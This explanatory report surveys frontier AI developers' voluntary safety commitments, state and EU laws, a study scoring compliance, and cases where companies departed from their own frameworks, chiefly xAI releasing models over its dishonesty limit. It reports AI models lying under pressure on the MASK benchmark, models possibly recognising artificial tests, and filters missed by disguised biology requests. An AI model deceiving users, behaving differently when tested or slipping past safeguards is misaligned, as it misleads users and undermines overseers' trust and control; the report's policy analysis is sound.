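# Frontier AI developers' compliance with government regulation and self-regulatory commitments

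## What have frontier AI developers promised, and what does the law require?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 they have made public promises about safety, many of them to governments, that carry no legal penalty if broken. Binding rules came later. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start in January 2027. The United States has no federal law of this kind.

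### Four kinds of obligation

"Compliance" can mean very different things depending on where the obligation comes from.

In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would let outside experts attack their new models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. No statute punishes a company for breaking this promise.

A company can also write its own policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, ties the company's safeguards to the capabilities its models turn out to have. Because the policy is Anthropic's own, the company can change it.

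A law can then require a company to follow the policy it wrote. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, for example, requires a large developer to publish a safety policy and comply with it. The state can sue a developer that doesn't, but it does not decide how strict the policy should be.

Last, a government can give a direct order. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of Italian users, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks.

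American state law relies heavily on making companies' own policies enforceable. In California, a large developer that ignores its own published policy in 2026 can be breaking the law, even if the policy is unchanged from 2025, when ignoring it only broke a promise.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

This policy is normally a safety framework, a document in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its version the Frontier Safety Framework. A typical framework names a few areas of danger, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and sets a capability threshold for each, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. The company tests each new model against the thresholds. If the model reaches one, the framework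 requires the company to put particular safeguards in place before going further, such as tighter security around the model or filters on what it will answer.

A system card, or model card, is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. It includes the developer's account of how it applied the rules in its framework to that model. To check whether a developer followed its framework, outsiders usually start by comparing the framework with the system card, so they depend on the developer for both documents.

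### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. In short, the companies undertook to:

1. red-team their models, internally and with outsiders;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model;
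4. give outsiders incentives to find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for users to tell when audio or video is AI-generated;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how people should use them;
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large social problems, such as cancer and climate change.

Companies signed up in three rounds. The first seven, on 21 July 2023, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (WilmerHale, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards*, 2023). Eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024). That brought the total to 16, but xAI never signed.

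How firmly a commitment binds a company depends a lot on its verb. It is hard to say what would count as failing at "prioritising" research. The sixth commitment is much easier to check, since it calls for a report on every significant new public release within scope, but that scope is unclear. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If the frontier means the models of July 2023, nearly every flagship model since then is covered. If it moves with the industry, a company whose new model merely matches its rivals' could claim that the model isn't covered.

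The document provides for no inspector or penalties, and almost nothing in it has a deadline. Researchers outside government later scored the companies against it on their own initiative. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The new state laws overlap with the commitments on dangerous capabilities and the security of model weights, but they have no rules on labelling AI-generated content or on bias. Much of the 2023 list therefore appears to be still in effect, though nobody is responsible for deciding whether it is.

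The second commitment also asked companies to establish or join a forum for shared safety standards. Within a week, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes guidance on testing and lets members exchange information about threats, but it does not police its members.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are broader in membership and more specific. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists 16 organisations, including xAI, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and Zhipu.ai of China. By 7 February 2025, the UK government had added more names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

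The safety framework became an international commitment in Seoul, where each signatory promised to publish one by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and describe what the company would do if it reached one. The strongest clause commits a company "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

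This is a serious promise, but each company chooses its own threshold, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. Companies may also change their approach over time if they publish their reasons. Signatories must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing whether they stick to their frameworks, so a company could meet this clause by stating that no outsiders do.

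In October 2023, the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, launched a reporting scheme for the code in February 2025. Companies that choose to take part answer a common questionnaire on how they identify risks, test models, secure them and handle incidents. The OECD does not audit the answers, but it publishes them, so readers can compare what companies report.

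The most recent promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia (mainly a chip company), OpenAI and xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies had signed earlier commitments in 2023 and in Seoul.

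The Accord runs to one page and asks each company for four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during development and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
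- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and sees that the company fixes what they turn up.

Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 text required an outside auditor. The Accord adds this requirement, but the company still picks the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the document creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. As the press accounts describe the four layers, none obliges a company to publish what the auditor finds, and none repeats the Seoul promise to halt a model that is too dangerous. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the Accord "morally binding", a description with no legal force, though the text leaves open that its measures could become law later.

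### What the law requires

California was the first state to enact a frontier AI law. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act, which lawmakers then replaced with a version much closer to California's law. Illinois became the third state on 6 July 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

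| Law | Date in force | Who is bound | Main duty | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports; Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation |
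| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same computing and revenue thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, with incident reports due within 72 hours; large developers must also register with the state | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Same computing and revenue thresholds | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | An auditor whom the developer hires; the state emergency management agency; Attorney General can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
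| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Providers that place such models on the EU market; extra duties for models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Document the model, respect EU copyright law and summarise the training data; with systemic risk, also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

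As of October 2026, only the Californian and European rules are in force, and the European Commission gained the power to fine model providers about two months ago. Providers have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the EU market before August 2025 comply. Following the EU's voluntary code of practice is one way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act.

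The three state laws share most of their requirements. The New York State Senate's final bill, for example, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten topics, including how the company sets its thresholds, uses outside assessors, secures model weights and manages risks from using its own models internally. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It must also publish a report with each new model, which can be an ordinary system card if it contains the required information. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This last rule may matter more than it seems, because careless safety claims that used to be a public relations problem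 can now cost a company money.

The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold above which the states count it as large, risks a penalty of 0.2% of that revenue for a first violation. The European ceiling for a large company is 3% of revenue, 15 times as high. The New York and Illinois texts also require developers below the revenue threshold to publish reports and disclose incidents, but the main penalty clauses apply only to large developers.

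Private citizens have little role in enforcement. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that only the state Attorneys General can seek the civil penalties, and that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations, though California lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. Enforcement therefore depends largely on how interested the three Attorneys General are in pursuing violations, and on what they can see from outside the companies.

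Illinois tries to deal with that second problem by requiring an independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that it is the only one of the three states to do so. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has "substantially complied". The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. These rules are much stricter than those for the outside audit in the White House Accord, but the audit requirement does not begin until 2028.

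### Three questions that people confuse

Someone who says that a company "complied" with a promise or a law may be answering any of three questions: whether the company did what was required, whether it showed that it did, and whether the requirement was demanding.

Scores based only on public documents are disclosure scores, which measure what a company has shown. Establishing what it actually did requires separate evidence. For example, a company that promised in 2023 to invest in protecting model weights might have excellent security but say nothing about it, since describing defences in detail helps attackers. An outside scorer who can read only public documents will give it a low mark. Another company might publish an impressive page on security while its actual security is weak. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move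 from having companies document how they manage risk to having them demonstrate that their processes work as intended.

Under the Illinois Act, the auditor checks whether a company followed its framework, but does not have to decide whether the thresholds in that framework were sensible. Even with a perfect audit, a company with a lax framework could pass every year, while a company with an ambitious one could fail.

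Under the New York and Illinois definitions, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer could therefore choose not to report a theft that hurt nobody and still comply with these incident rules, even though most people would call that theft a serious safety incident.

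## Did companies keep their 2023 promises to the White House?

By the end of 2024, the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments had published evidence that they had done a little over half of what they promised. They may have done some of the rest without disclosing it, but how much is unknown.

The estimate comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. They scored all 16 signatories on what each had made public by 31 December 2024. OpenAI's score is based on o1 and Anthropic's on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both companies have since replaced those models, and any of the 16 may have published much more.

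### From eight promises to 480 scores

The White House text includes no test for whether a company has done enough, so Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, using the text's own wording. They split the commitment on public reporting into seven indicators and the one on rewarding outsiders who report flaws into two.

Some of these questions only make sense about a particular model, so the authors picked each company's flagship. They relied partly on a change the White House made to the wording in September 2023, when the second group of companies signed. The scope changed from models stronger than the industry's frontier, in the July text, to models stronger than the company's own best, which is much easier to apply. Some of the picks are debatable. For Google, they chose Gemini 1.0, although Google had already released Gemini 1.5. For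 Microsoft, they chose its own Phi-4, although Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service.

The researchers then collected each company's main blog posts, technical reports, system cards, product policies and safety frameworks by hand. Next they used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search engine, what each company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit each indicator, and they read the documents it linked to. They set out to use only what companies had deliberately published, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because it gives each company control over its own score. It also means that a breach exposed in the newspapers could not lower a company's score.

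Two authors independently scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, recording a source and a quotation for each score. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise. The two authors agreed on 363 of the 480 company-indicator pairs (75.6%), and all four authors discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score.

The paper describes the scorers' 75.6% match rate as "substantial agreement", which is a little generous. Two people who each answered yes at random 53% of the time, about the share of yes answers in the final scores, would agree about half the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, would then be roughly (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51, which is usually labelled "moderate". The two scorers differed on about seven of the 30 indicators for an average company.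 Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two companies means very little.

The paper describes no stage at which a company saw its scores or contested them before publication. The reason and source for every score are public, so a company can dispute them afterwards.

### One commitment, scored

The seventh commitment, on societal risks, shows how this worked. In it the companies promised, in general terms, to strengthen their trust and safety teams, support research on AI safety, improve privacy and protect children. The authors turned each of those promises into an indicator. For OpenAI they found the following:

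| Indicator | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Empowers its trust and safety team | A Safety and Security Committee, but no relevant mention of a trust and safety team | 0 |
| Advances AI safety research | The Preparedness Framework | 1 |
| Advances privacy | Documents on limiting personal information in training and in the model's output | 1 |
| Protects children | Partnerships with two organisations that fight child sexual abuse material | 1 |

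OpenAI gets three out of four, or 75%. At least one of these scores is debatable. The paper's criterion for the second indicator requires research or research tools, but the Preparedness Framework is a company policy. The paper is stricter with Adobe, which gets no point for its fairness research because the paper does not count it as safety research, even though the commitment's title includes avoiding harmful bias.

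Each company's total score is the share of the 30 indicators it satisfied. OpenAI satisfied 25, or 83.3%. Apple satisfied four, or 13.3%, by belonging to a government-run safety consortium, reporting what its models can do, and publishing research on safety and on privacy.

Every indicator has equal weight, so the public reporting commitment counts three and a half times as much as the commitment on outside reports of flaws. Weighting every commitment equally instead would lower the average across companies from 53% to 49% and put Microsoft slightly ahead of Google.

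### Who scored what

| Company | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% | July 2023 |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% | July 2023 |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% | July 2023 |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% | July 2023 |
| Amazon | 20 | 66.7% | July 2023 |
| Meta | 20 | 66.7% | July 2023 |
| IBM | 16 | 53.3% | September 2023 |
| Nvidia | 15 | 50.0% | September 2023 |
| Salesforce | 15 | 50.0% | September 2023 |
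| Palantir | 14 | 46.7% | September 2023 |
| Cohere | 13 | 43.3% | September 2023 |
| Scale AI | 12 | 40.0% | September 2023 |
| Adobe | 11 | 36.7% | September 2023 |
| Inflection | 11 | 36.7% | July 2023 |
| Stability AI | 11 | 36.7% | September 2023 |
| Apple | 4 | 13.3% | July 2024 |

These totals come from the paper's indicator-by-indicator score sheet. The paper's text lists Palantir and Scale AI at 36.7% each, but only the score sheet's totals produce the published averages. The mean score is 53.3%.

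The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that grew out of the commitments, took the top six places. They averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and September signers averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the July signers' existing business better. They think the extra two months made little difference because both groups had at least 15 months before the cutoff.

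These two findings are nearly the same, because six of the seven July signatories are the six Forum members. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the Forum and scored 36.7%, below the average for the September group. One company proves nothing, but there is no sign here that signing early mattered by itself. Forum membership doesn't directly explain much either. It earned members points on two indicators about sharing information, but without those two, the gap between members and the rest shrinks only from 34 points to about 30. A simpler explanation is that the Forum's members are mostly very large companies that build leading models and publish long documents about them, which is what the rubric rewards.

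The commitments themselves also scored very differently.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with large social problems | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
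| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |

The top average, 92% for labelling, overstates compliance. Half of the companies got full marks because their flagship models produce no audio or images, so they had nothing to label. The eight whose models do produce audio or images averaged 84%, which is still the best result in the study. Apple was the one outlier, scoring zero. It had said it would label AI-generated images in their metadata, but the study found no evidence that it had done so.

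The average score of 34% for rewarding outside reports is probably too low. The commitment lets companies either set up a new bounty scheme or "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". The rubric has a separate indicator for each option, so a company that did only one scored 50%, though it had arguably done all it promised. This applies to Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta, and giving them full credit would raise the average to 50%.

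Companies scored lowest on the commitment to model-weight security. Eleven scored zero, Amazon and Google met one of the three indicators, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI met two, and none met all three. These headline figures count Palantir among the zeros. The published paper also gives a higher average, 23%, based on a score sheet that gives Palantir all three points by default because, as far as the authors know, it is not a frontier developer. The commitment ranks last on either average.

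### What a zero can mean

Only the sixth commitment promised public reports, so a company could keep any of the other seven and still score zero. The study therefore can't show that the eleven companies left their models unguarded.

The scoring notes show how often this might apply. For 14 of Apple's 26 zeros, the notes report only a lack of relevant evidence. For the other 12, they describe evidence that fell short. For instance, Apple had run red-teaming projects, but its technical report did not name the risks its internal testers looked for. IBM and Nvidia both sell security services, but neither clearly disclosed using them to protect its own model weights. They probably do, but the rubric gives no credit for likelihood. Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats but had not shown that it had started.

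Wang and colleagues concede that companies may satisfy commitments without publishing evidence of it. They still think it fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because the promises were public and prominent, one of their stated aims was to earn public trust, and the companies themselves speak in favour of transparency. The researchers also accept that full openness about security could weaken it. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, which suggests that the others could disclose at least that much without harm.

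Saying that a programme against insider threats exists tells an attacker almost nothing, which is a good reason for companies to disclose it. But a company's silence isn't evidence that it broke its commitment. For seven of the eight commitments, the zeros therefore show little more than that the public can't check whether companies complied.

The study's best evidence of broken promises concerns the sixth commitment, which differs from the others because it was a promise to publish. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps to advertise the models. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations that met the study's standard, and only five (Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) reported the results of adversarial testing. Only Anthropic met all seven indicators.

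The paper counted only evaluations of severe risks, such as help with weapons or harm to children, so Apple, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia got no credit for the other kinds of safety tests they had published. The commitment's scope is also unclear, so a company could argue that it didn't cover a modest model.

Some companies have published their own accounts of how they kept their promises, but the researchers who scored them did not always accept these accounts. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by releasing documents about its models' abilities and limits. The researchers counted those documents as public reporting and gave Meta its information-sharing points for its Forum membership instead. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, but got no point because it did not specify that the bounty covers its AI systems.

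A score of 1 can mislead as well. Companies received credit for any step towards a commitment, even if they were also doing something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships, although, according to the paper, the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in one public event in 2023, although the promise was to red-team every major release.

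### Did the promises change anything?

A company can also keep a promise by continuing what it was already doing. The study cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior, because it has no earlier scores for the same companies and no comparison group of similar companies that never signed.

Some of the points clearly reward conduct that predates the commitments. Meta got two of its 20 points for a climate research partnership and a free AI course, which it had already described in 2022, the year before it signed. Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a document from 2019. Both companies supported such work, as the text asked, so they are not in breach, but these points don't measure what the commitments achieved.

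Journalists who looked at the same promises earlier found a similar pattern. In July 2024, a year after the promises were made, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, and less evidence on sharing information, outside reporting and public reporting. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* also found shortfalls. Several people who spoke to Transformer still defended the commitments as a good first step, because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules in action. That defence is still fairly strong despite the low scores, since a prototype can be useful by showing what goes wrong.

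### Promises that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues draw three recommendations from what went wrong. One is that a commitment should name its goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. Another is that commitments should fit the companies that make them, since it makes little sense to ask a firm that largely doesn't build models to guard model weights. They cite a 2024 set of White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their platforms.

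The third recommendation, that commitments come with a means of public verification, matters most for checking whether a promise was kept. For example, each company could report, six months after signing, what it did for each item. The paper suggests that these reports also make clear whether the company changed its behaviour, which would partly make up for the missing baseline. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each. The paper recommends this format to other companies but notes that a list of actions doesn't prove that the actions were enough.

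Later researchers have found similar design faults. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the White House and Seoul commitments, together with the companies' own safety policies, as a way of governing AI. It rates them "failing" on four of six dimensions and "strained" on the other two. It does not rate whether individual companies kept their promises.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 fixed one of the faults, because a company that has published no safety framework has plainly missed the February 2025 deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, still had no published framework in November 2025. They had missed the deadline by about nine months, which is a firmer finding than any score of zero for model-weight security.

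Publication did not make the rest of the promise easy to check, though. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published since Seoul against 65 weighted criteria, many of which draw on industries with long experience of managing risk, such as aviation and nuclear power. They assessed what the frameworks commit companies to do, not whether the companies do it. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in so young a field. They were more concerned that many of the commitments are so vague that an outsider with the full text would struggle to tell whether the company had kept them.

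## Do companies follow the safety frameworks they publish?

Companies do not always follow the safety frameworks they publish. In 2025 xAI released at least two models whose dishonesty scores were over the limit in its own framework, according to results xAI published. The accusations against Google are harder to judge because only Google has the evidence that would settle them. In other cases, companies have added safeguards or held a model back because of what their tests found.

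### Who published a framework, and when

The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul to publish were due in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs well before then, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, was already comparing them in August 2024. The December 2025 edition of that comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), lists nine more companies with a published policy: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. The list does not show whether those nine met the February deadline.

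The other eight signatories had not published a framework. At least one still had not done so in June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published framework at Z.ai, the Chinese company that signed in Seoul as Zhipu.ai, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not published one either, but they never signed the Seoul commitments.

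Some of the published frameworks also seem to lack things the companies promised to include. Each was supposed to set thresholds for intolerable risk. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, but not in those from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. METR's category is a little narrower than the Seoul wording, so this doesn't prove that the three fell short. Cohere's policy is the only one in which METR found no conditions for halting either deployment or development.

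xAI's case shows how little a company could publish and still claim to have met the deadline. An early copy of xAI's framework (2025) has the date 10 February 2025 in its file name, the day the French summit opened, but it was a draft. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) applied only to future models "not currently in development", and where the thresholds should have been it had placeholders such as "X%", each with a sample figure. xAI promised an updated version within three months and took six. In the meantime it released its flagship, Grok 4, in July 2025 without a system card, and did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether one existed. The card appeared in August along with the finished framework.

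Six of the draft's sample thresholds concerned dangerous knowledge and skills in biology and hacking. Grok 4 exceeded all six, according to scores in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). For example, it got 60% on a test of practical virology, where the draft's threshold was 15%. None of the six appeared in the August framework. The sample threshold that did appear there was a 50% limit on dishonesty, and Grok 4 scored 43% on that.

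This was not a breach, because the figures were only examples and the draft didn't make clear whether they applied before or after safeguards. xAI does appear to have kept the limit its model could meet and dropped the ones it couldn't, though it may have had better reasons.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the finished version, came out on 20 August 2025. It sets two numerical conditions for releasing a model, and the one for loss of control is "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

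MASK is a public set of test questions that measures whether a model will contradict its beliefs under pressure. The tester puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a would-be visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks the same question neutrally, in a separate conversation, to find out what the model believes. If the model has a consistent belief and its answer under pressure explicitly contradicts that belief, the answer counts as a lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which this happens.

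Evasive answers and refusals count in the model's favour, so a 50% limit on lying is even looser than it sounds. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the watchdog blog AI Lab Watch, cites an older model, Grok 2, which lied on 63% of questions, was honest on 14%, and dodged the rest or had no clear belief.

Six days after publishing the limit, xAI issued a card for Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives its dishonesty rate as 71.9%. xAI's cards report these results for that model and others:

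| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Under 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
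| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27% (modified test) | Yes |

xAI did not mention the limit in the Grok Code Fast 1 card, but it did defend the score. It said that it had built the model for coding, that it did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, and that the result therefore did not "currently pose serious concerns". It added that the model was weaker than Grok 4 in every category of dangerous capability it had measured. Part of the dishonesty, it suggested, might come from safety training that taught the model to answer anything not clearly prohibited.

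However, the limit has no exception for coding models. xAI also said in the same card that it ran the test because customers could use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general chat model. AI Lab Watch's post questions why coding would be out of scope. A coding model that acts on its own inside a company's systems is one of the more obvious loss-of-control risks.

xAI had a better argument available. Elsewhere in the framework it allows that for some types of release the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". AI Lab Watch treats the 50% limit as unconditional, which overlooks this clause. But xAI didn't claim to be using it. Its only example of the clause is a model with risky hacking abilities going to trusted parties who would use it for defence, which is a long way from a coding model on general sale. Microsoft, which offers the model through its cloud service,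 ran its own tests and found it less safe than the other models it had evaluated and sold the same way, according to Microsoft's *Grok Code Fast 1*.

The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported the release as a violation, citing xAI's own documents. That reading seems right on the policy's plain wording, although xAI has admitted only the score. xAI had not replied to AI Lab Watch's criticism about a week after it was first published, according to the Substack copy of the post. The best evidence in xAI's favour would be a record from before the release showing that someone at the company had compared the 71.9% score with the limit and decided that the benefits justified an exception. xAI's framework says the company may publish regular reviews of its own adherence, and a review covering August 2025 would show whether anyone made that decision.

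### A second model over the limit

Grok 4 Fast is arguably the worse case. It is a general-purpose model, so the argument about coding doesn't apply. Customers can switch off its step-by-step reasoning to get faster answers, and in that mode it lied on 63% of the questions. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) again leaves out the limit and rates the model low-risk overall.

That card is also hard to reconcile with another part of the framework. In August, xAI had written that it uses the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation, to directly tell its models not to deceive users. In September, it disclosed that Grok 4 Fast's system prompt contained no explicit instruction of this kind, although it wrote elsewhere in the same card that it had put the measure in place. When testers added an honesty instruction, the dishonesty rate fell to 21% with reasoning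 and 54% without, so the non-reasoning mode would have failed even with the instruction.

xAI could reply that the limit applies to a model as a whole, and that the reasoning mode passed. The card makes no such argument, and the framework doesn't explain how to treat a model with two modes. A dated decision showing which reading xAI adopted before the release would help here too.

Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives Grok 4.1 "an honesty rate of 49%", but xAI's model card reports 49% as the *dishonesty* rate, so the model narrowly passed. The test has 1,000 questions, so chance alone could move a score near 50% by about three points either way, and a rerun could easily have exceeded the limit.

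The 27% for Grok 4.20 is a clearer pass, but xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) says the company used a modified version of MASK and doesn't explain the changes. The improvement may be real, but the score isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

xAI's other numerical condition is ambiguous in a way that matters. A model must answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge, but the framework doesn't specify whether that includes requests disguised to get past the safeguards. For Grok 4.1, the filter that screens such requests missed 3% of the plain biology ones and 20% of those that came with an attack designed to fool it. If attacks count, 20% is four times the limit. Even then it might not be a breach, because the model itself can refuse a request that the filter lets through, and xAI gave no combined figure.

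AI Lab Watch, which accused xAI of breaking the honesty rule, also thinks it was a bad rule. MASK mostly tests whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to. That has little to do with whether the model would secretly pursue its own goals, which is usually the concern when people talk about losing control. A model may also behave well because it recognises an artificial test. On this view, the scores of 71.9% for Grok Code Fast 1 and 27% for Grok 4.20 are weak evidence of how dangerous either model is.

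This criticism of MASK is fairly convincing, but it does little to excuse xAI, which chose both the test and the limit. xAI kept both after two of its models had exceeded the limit. They appear in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the version it wrote that December to comply with California's new law.

### Google's Deep Think update

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. She makes a different kind of accusation against Google. Google's framework, as she quotes it, commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared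 with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, Google added that it had also run "additional safety evaluations", which it said showed the model was safe to release. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, the public used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the older one.

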